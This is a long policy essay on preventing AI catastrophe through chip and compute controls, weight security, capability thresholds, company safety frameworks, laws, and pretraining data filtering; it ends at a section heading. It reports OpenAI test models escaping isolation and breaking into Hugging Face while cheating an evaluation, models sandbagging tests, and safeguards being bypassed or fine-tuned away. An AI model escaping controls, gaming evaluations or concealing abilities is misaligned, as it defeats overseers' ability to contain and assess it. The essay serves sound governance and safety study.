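# Preventing AI catastrophe by limiting dangerous capability, controlling access to consequential resources, and stopping uncontrolled spread

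## What prevention has to keep possible

Preventive measures against AI catastrophe are rules, technical controls and security practices that act before an AI system contributes to large-scale harm. Some limit what the systems can do. Others limit who can obtain the systems or the specialised chips used to train them, or what people and AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) can access with AI's help. Most concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. No such measure is perfect, so much of its value lies in keeping intervention possible. An intervention is any later act that stops or corrects an AI system or its use, such as refusing a request, withdrawing a user's access, shutting a system down or halting a training run.

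### The catastrophes at issue

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause: malicious use, competitive races between companies or militaries, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. An accident, such as a leaked model, matters mostly because it can lead to one of the others. The outcomes to prevent are therefore mass-casualty misuse, loss of control and AI-driven conflict.

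Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician in 2025 and accused him of trying to extract ricin, a lethal toxin, for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a lead investigator said the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, responded that the information was already online. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, because the preparations were generally crude. The case is good evidence that would-be attackers consult chatbots, but it does little to show that chatbots make them much more dangerous. Biologists interviewed by the newspaper disagreed about who benefits. Several doubted that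 a novice could build a virus from a chatbot's instructions, but some of them worried that experienced scientists could use chatbots to plan and refine an attack.

A more recent example of loss of control came in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test got past the controls that should have isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI was still able to stop the test runs, quarantine the model chiefly responsible and delay the training of others. But the alert that prompted this response came on 19 July, eight days after the agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's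 machines.

It is harder to attribute a conflict to AI, since people start wars for many reasons. In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, apparently the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Iranian news agency's explanation that the Bahrain site supported enemy military and intelligence work. It also cites press reports that the US military had used the AI model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to identify targets. AI was a tool and perhaps a target in that war, but nothing suggests that AI caused it.

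The worry for later wars is that AI advice could escalate a crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, and after a nuclear-level move the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Some of this comes from the game's design, which gave one side risk-tolerant leaders and included random accidents that made moves more escalatory in 86% of the matches. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026), Payne said that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists.

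### From chips to harm

The same chain of steps leads to all of these outcomes, and the people able to break it change along the way.

A small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and lithography machines, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Governments can intervene here with export controls, sales records and conditions on buyers. The chips supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. The largest installations are hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems of more than 100,000 chips that cost billions of dollars, and Epoch AI, a research group, lists a data centre with the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a capital cost of $35 billion and an electrical capacity of 1.1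 gigawatts. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

Training, the next link, adjusts billions of numbers inside a model using an enormous quantity of data. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer can pause or abandon a run while it is under way, and a government can order the developer to do so if it knows about the run and has the legal power.

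A trained model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers it has learned, and anyone with a copy can run it. Barnett puts the weights of the top openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once the file exists, preventing its spread depends more on the developer's security staff than on customs officers. If a thief shares the file with a small group, the police may still stop it from spreading further, but they could hardly prove that no other copy exists. Anyone with a copy can also change the model's behaviour or abilities through further training, called fine-tuning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the compute this usually requires at under 1% of that used in the original training.

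Most people use a model through a service and never hold its weights. The developer runs the model on its own machines (running a trained model is called inference) and returns the answers. The developer can therefore see requests, refuse some, close accounts and withdraw the model altogether. However, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. The developer can at least fix weaknesses in a service that it controls.

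It cannot do so for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says these models enable research and widen access to powerful tools, but concludes that nobody can contain them after release because others can fine-tune away the built-in safeguards. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. This overall lag is a rough guide to any particular dangerous skill, but it suggests that the period in which a single developer can withhold such a skill may be short.

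To cause large effects, a capable person or AI agent still needs a consequential resource, such as synthetic DNA, money, more chips, weapons, or the controls of a power grid. Many organizations, most of them outside the AI industry, can intervene at this point. A DNA supplier can refuse an order, a bank can freeze a transfer, a grid operator can keep an AI agent away from its switches, and an army can require a human decision before firing. They don't need to know which model the person or agent used, so these controls are useful even after a model has spread.

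The emergency services come next, and they may have little time. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of being detected and sequenced.

### Why training is easier to restrain than inference

Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the model can then run on a cluster of only a few. To prevent such a training run, a government has to watch the sites that hold tens of thousands of chips, but to prevent the use of an existing model, it has to watch every site that holds a handful, for as long as any copy survives. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had argued three years earlier that far more people could misuse one of the most advanced models than could build one, because such models then cost tens of millions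 of dollars to create and vastly less to use.

Rivals cannot rely on deletion to reverse the development of a dangerous model, because neither can verify that the other has deleted every copy. Ordinary training spreads many copies across different chips and saves numerous intermediate versions, and the developer could secretly keep one. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even a state that honestly destroyed its model might be unable to convince another state that it had.

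The contrast needs qualifying, because a few chips can run one copy of a model but many uses need many copies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing fleet reached the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips in 2025, for research and training as well as for serving around a billion users. Someone with stolen weights and a small cluster could run only a few copies. That could be enough for a poisoner who needs one good answer, but probably not for someone trying to automate a whole research laboratory.

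The line between training and inference is also blurring. Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that limits on training compute do not capture this. Barnett accepts that the sharp distinction depends on how AI is currently built. His partial answer is that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of inference, it may be feasible only on large clusters, which a government would be monitoring anyway. This answer holds only while the amount of inference needed stays large.

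### How the option of restraint can disappear

Barnett asks whether major governments could still restrict further frontier AI development if they came to believe it posed unacceptable risks. He identifies fifteen ways they could lose that ability, sorts them into four groups, and grades each by how hard it would be to undo.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
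|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of hardware governance | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | |
| Erosion of limits on training compute | | Training distributed over many small sites; failure of research restrictions | Continued algorithmic progress (more capability from the same compute); new paradigms and heavier use of inference |
| Catastrophically dangerous models | | | Development; release; release of models that can run and copy themselves without people |
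| Loss of political feasibility | Influence of AI companies; states refusing verification; weak deterrence and enforcement | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

Four pathways count as reversible, six as difficult and five as almost impossible. These grades understate the danger because one pathway can lead to another. In Barnett's table of dependencies, eight of the other fourteen pathways can directly cause the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, and two of those eight, subverted monitoring and refused verification, are graded "reversible". A state that turns inspectors away this year may admit them next year, but if it trains such a model in between, they will arrive too late to prevent it.

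These grades are Barnett's own judgements and are not based on measurements. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to the development of more capable AI. His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is also wide. It includes models that could substantially speed up the building of a harmful successor, and models that someone could modify either to do that or to cause harm directly. If only directly harmful models count, the window closes later. Still, the argument about copies does not depend on his politics, and his immediate proposals (tracking chips, keeping their supply chain concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, reporting capabilities, diplomacy) fall well short of a halt.

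He wants governments to act early because nobody can currently say where a point of no return lies. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips are too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. But this advice would justify almost any precaution at almost any time, and controls on AI have dangers of their own, since whoever can restrict AI can also decide who may have it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes a warning that control over compute can also "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes", and recommends that such rules expire unless lawmakers renew them. These dangers seem a stronger reason to prefer measures that are inexpensive and easy to repeal than to do nothing while the pathways in the right-hand column stay open.

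The underlying analysis comes from Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They identified three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, during development or after release. Safeguards on a deployed model can fail, because it is hard to specify what a model should do and because users keep looking for ways around the restrictions. Models also spread through open release, imitation or theft. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

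The separation matters because each problem makes a different intervention ineffective. A developer will not halt a training run over a danger it has not noticed. Refusals do little once users can bypass them, and withdrawing a service does not remove a copy from someone else's computer. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation has to apply during a model's development, at its release and afterwards.

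A preventive measure can therefore be judged by which intervention it preserves, for how long, and against whom. For example, a developer that keeps its weights private and sells access can still refuse or withdraw that access. This is effective only until someone else's open-weight model can do the same things, which may take less than a year. It also works much less well against an intelligence service that can steal the weights than against paying customers.

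## Deciding when a model is too dangerous to continue

Someone has to decide when a model is dangerous enough to justify halting its training, delaying its release or guarding it more heavily. Developers and regulators try to settle part of that decision before there is a finished product with customers waiting. Some use a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability. Others use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Capability tracks the danger more closely, but a developer can only estimate whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, whereas it can calculate the compute before training begins.

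### From a threat to a trigger

Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to continue starts with a threat scenario that describes who would do the harm, what the model would contribute, and what stops these people now. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Claude's developer, Anthropic, contains two scenarios for chemical and biological weapons. In one, people with no more than an undergraduate science degree use a model to make and deploy a known type of weapon. In the other, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs designs a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

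Anthropic assumes that the well-funded team's obstacle is a lack of expertise, since perhaps only hundreds of people in the world could do the hardest design work. It therefore sets the threshold at the point where the team could use a model in place of one of those specialists, all the way from design to dissemination. Its baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a developer could compare each model with the slightly weaker one before it and never find a dangerous increase.

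Developers cannot ethically test whether a model helps someone start a pandemic, so evaluators use substitutes such as exam questions, planning exercises and supervised laboratory tasks. Even good substitutes support only limited conclusions. Suppose a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 100 straight failures is (1 − p)^100, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.03. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 3%. A user who made 100 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row. Those attempts must also be independent, so repeated tries at the same puzzle would not be enough.

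Models keep improving between tests, so the warning threshold has to be set somewhat below the dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's early policy asked for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. When it revised the policy in October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not yet predict such a margin with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

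Anthropic's current policy gives an illustration in which compute triples each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin would last ln 6 / ln 9 years, or about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the margin would last less than five months, which is shorter than the interval between tests.

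Finally, the developer has to set out what happens when a model reaches a risk threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an if-then rule: if measured risk reaches a stated level, measured protection must reach a stated level too, and if it can't, the developer pauses. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had this form. Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had put in place the next level of safeguards, ASL-3, and checked that nothing stronger was necessary.

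### What the companies have promised

Anthropic gave up much of that structure in February 2026. Its current policy, version 3.4, has thresholds for the two weapons scenarios, for AI systems with enough access to carry out sabotage, and for automated research. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and, in a separate column, what the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For automated research, they include security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale by the research organisation RAND, and a strong argument that neither insiders nor the models themselves could cause a catastrophe.

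The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a capability "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and requires safeguards before releasing a model with that capability. It rates a capability "Critical" if it could create new routes to severe harm, and requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI may adjust these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

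The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Early-warning tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. Once a model reaches a level, the company reviews a written case that the risk is acceptable before releasing the model. For AI research, it also does this review before large internal deployments.

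Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' versions of such documents against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, as well as governance, and each score was supported with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall isn't due to a lack of known methods.

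Companies scored lowest in areas that directly affect the decision to stop. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Unless a developer states the probability and severity of harm it would accept, outsiders cannot tell whether it has set its threshold correctly. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet listed. Companies also tended to write "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as a pause, and did not make clear who could veto a decision to go ahead.

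These scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The scorers mostly marked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. SaferAI staff also helped design the benchmark, and the scores were published in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. I would not read 34% as a third of the necessary safety. The finding about vague wording is more reliable because anyone can check it against the texts.

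### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold avoids most of these arguments. The developer can calculate the figure in advance, and a regulator can compare it with the chips and electricity used. Existing laws rely on it to decide who has to follow the rules, and none of those below makes anyone stop training at the line. (A ban above a compute cap would put the same kind of number to a much more drastic use.)

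Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes a US federal law that would combine the 10^25 FLOP threshold with tests of company size.

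| Rule | Who has to comply | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Notify the Commission within two weeks; test the model, including by simulated attack; reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
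| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Anthropic's proposal | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Test for four risks; publish a framework and a risk report every six months; engage an outside evaluator; report critical incidents within 15 days | Fines that rise with revenue; possibly a ban on further releases |

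Compute therefore determines which developers must have a framework, and the framework contains the capability thresholds. In Europe, a developer can show compliance by signing the AI Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks. The fine is also small, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

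Anthropic goes further than the state laws on enforcement, but only by listing options. A government agency could prohibit further releases if a developer skipped the required evaluation, or if the developer or the outside evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. To limit abuse, lawmakers could bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, or require it to go to court. These safeguards would also prevent the agency from acting on a danger that neither the developer nor the evaluator had found.

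All four rules share a weakness because a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. If algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for a given ability by a factor r each year, a tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln r years, which is 2.1 years at r = 3 and under seven months at r = 60. After a tenfold fall, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP when California wrote its law would need only 10^25, which is below the state's threshold, and its dangerous abilities would be unchanged.

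Regulators could keep lowering the compute threshold, but each cut would cover more harmless models. Anthropic suggests reviewing the threshold annually and says one based on capabilities may eventually have to replace it. The size tests in Anthropic's proposal, like the revenue tests in the two states, also exempt small companies. This is reasonable while only rich companies can train dangerous models, but once small companies can, the exemption will cover the developers least likely to have a security team.

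### Tests that understate ability

Compute is easier to measure than capability. A capability test shows what a model did under the evaluators' conditions, and other people may get more out of it. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out ability, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged the resulting risk low. But a user, or a thief who has the weights, will try these techniques immediately. This kind of failure usually shows up after release, when people find that a model can do something it failed to do in testing.

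A model may also recognise a test and conceal dangerous abilities. Stelling and colleagues list this "sandbagging" among the features that set AI apart from older high-risk industries. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will keep sabotage risk low, partly because its models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. In the worked example above, such concealment would be a more serious problem than the small number of attempts. The 3% limit depends on the model behaving in use as it did in the trials. If it doesn't, 3,000 clean attempts are no more reassuring than 100. Evaluators can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as records of real use or the model's internal workings, but that evidence is harder to turn into a pass mark.

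Developers also run out of tests that are hard enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. Anthropic had this problem by February 2026, when it said that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the company's AI research threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

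One of those assessments was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the resulting risk report and found that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that was not available until after the model's release.

### The case of automated AI research

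Anthropic treats automated AI research as a separate danger because faster progress could bring all the other dangers forward at once. Its threshold can be met in two ways. The first is for models to be able to replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to advance at twice the rate seen without significant help from AI. For the second, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continued progress must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

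METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this is largely an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary, reports that the index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

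*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The all-company figure is below the threshold of 2, but the range extends well to either side of it, so the published numbers are not precise enough to show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

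METR had better evidence, but most of it is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, since rivals could use an account of what speeds up AI research to speed up their own. The redactions also mean that the public has to take METR's word for an important conclusion. METR took no payment for the work, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions.

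Anthropic's statements had been moving closer to the threshold for months. In the public version of its August risk report, it said that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

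*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed for its share offering within about two weeks. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and by how fast its work was advancing overall. It had not observed a doubling in its current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the test of pace applies to the company's progress across models.

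Acting on a forecast seems right to me. Benchmark scores reflect research that is already finished, so a company that waits for them to prove a doubling will act too late. The drawback is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

The consequences were modest, and development did not stop. Under its policy, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, deeper checks of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. It has promised to delay development only if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the filing, it said it was still evaluating the implications.

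Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, reads its findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress requires researchers' labour to speed up roughly tenfold. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic gains, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic gains must come two to three times as fast. Those gains depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two count equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. The model is very simple and the self-reports are weak support for it, but under other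 assumptions too, research staff must speed up by much more than the progress they produce.

Faster progress could also make compute thresholds outdated sooner. In Anthropic's illustration, doubled progress means effective compute grows 81-fold a year. If physical compute still only triples each year, algorithms have to supply a factor of 27, up from 3. If those gains spread to other developers, the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in a little over eight months instead of 2.1 years, and a legislature could hardly amend its threshold that often.

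### Thresholds that move as they come near

Critics suspect that a company will rewrite a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's policy changes give this suspicion some support. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats covered. On 10 February 2026 it said that it could no longer confidently rule out, without subjective judgement, that a model had reached its AI research threshold. Two weeks later it replaced the policy containing that threshold.

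Smaller changes of wording can matter too. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the progress of AI, not the productivity of researchers, and called the edit a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. But if Cotra's arithmetic is roughly right, productivity would have doubled long before progress did, so anyone who thought the text meant productivity would have expected the alarm much earlier. The current version compares progress with the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, which is a higher bar than the 2018–2024 average would be.

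Anthropic's main reason for the February rewrite is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. Both points have force, and the history of Anthropic's own tests makes the second hard to dispute. But every developer can make the first argument about its competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards slide across the industry. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before it had been tested.

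The rewrite did introduce regular risk reports and a path to outside review. Without those, METR would have had no August estimate to dispute. Stelling and colleagues ask for a record of changes with reasons, because outsiders otherwise cannot tell an honest adjustment from a retreat from earlier commitments. Anthropic publishes such a record, and most of the criticisms here of its changing thresholds are based on it.

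## Keeping dangerous knowledge and skills out of a model

A developer that expects its next model to cross a capability threshold can try to build it without the dangerous ability. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), language models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when they learn to predict trillions of words of text. Later stages, called post-training, turn the model into an assistant and teach it to refuse certain requests. Teaching a model to refuse does not remove the knowledge from its weights, so fine-tuning can make that knowledge available again.

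A removal method should leave the model bad at the forbidden subject and good at everything else. It should also be tamper-resistant, so that restoring the ability takes a great deal of further training. Making a model fail a test on that subject is fairly easy, but tamper resistance has proved much harder to achieve.

### Unlearning after training

The cheapest approach is to pretrain on everything and then remove the unwanted knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a leading method, RMU. The developer collects text on the forbidden subject and some harmless text, then fine-tunes the model so that the forbidden text produces random internal signals while the harmless text produces the same signals as before. The model then does badly on the subject, and the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining,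 the most expensive stage of training.

These methods seem to disconnect the knowledge rather than remove it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo them. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples.) They also tested circuit breaking, a related technique that diverts the signals produced by forbidden text. It quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company adapting such a model to its own documents might restore the dangerous knowledge by accident. EleutherAI argues in a companion post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only where people use the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

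### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes dangerous text before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters.

The researchers targeted the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on this biology. If a training document contained at least two of the terms, a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then judged whether it was really about the targeted biology. About 92% of the training documents skipped this second stage, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model.

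Each model learned from 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the last 50 billion of them in a final phase with more instructional and specialised text. The strict version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the key terms flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. The milder version used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

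The team first fixed the test, because a model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers. On a version where the model had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model, although circuit breaking lowered scores further. The team saw no overall decline in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

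When researchers tried to restore the knowledge, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times what the post-training methods could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is still not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this safeguard would cost under $100 in computing, assuming that the attacker already has suitable text.

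O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be the real bottleneck, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. This seems plausible for practical know-how that experts seldom write down, but less convincing for subjects where the important papers are already public.

The filter also removed much harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a precision of 44% for *Deep Ignorance*'s detection of hazardous biology, so more than half of the flagged documents were outside the target category. Standard benchmarks showed no damage from this, but they would not necessarily detect the loss of a specialised branch of medicine.

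Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models with and without the filter. Of the six kinds of classifier they compared, the most accurate needed too much computation to run on the whole collection, so they used a much smaller model that had done almost as well in trials. When they added the most accurate classifier as a second check, the filter stopped working, and the score on harmful questions rose slightly. They suspect this happened because the artificial documents used in the trials differed too much from real ones.

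The chosen filter lowered accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general benchmarks did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model was not much better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

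Two follow-ups in 2026 made filtering stronger. Rathi and Radford hid individual tokens, because a useful document may contain only a few dangerous sentences. Their models were too small to show real weapons skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, while after document filtering it took 1.5 times as many as after RMU. Token filtering also made the model slightly worse at biology. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, so knowing less about medicine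 did not stop it from recognising what to refuse.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses the forbidden knowledge. Between ordinary training steps, the method runs steps in the opposite direction on the forbidden text, which makes the model worse at predicting it. In a one-billion-parameter model, restoring medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took over 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone.

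These models are all small by current standards, and the evidence on how size affects filtering is mixed. Filtering reduces the forbidden ability more in larger models, but Rathi and Radford found that larger models also need less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to recover it. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share grows with size in protein models.

### Putting the knowledge in removable parts

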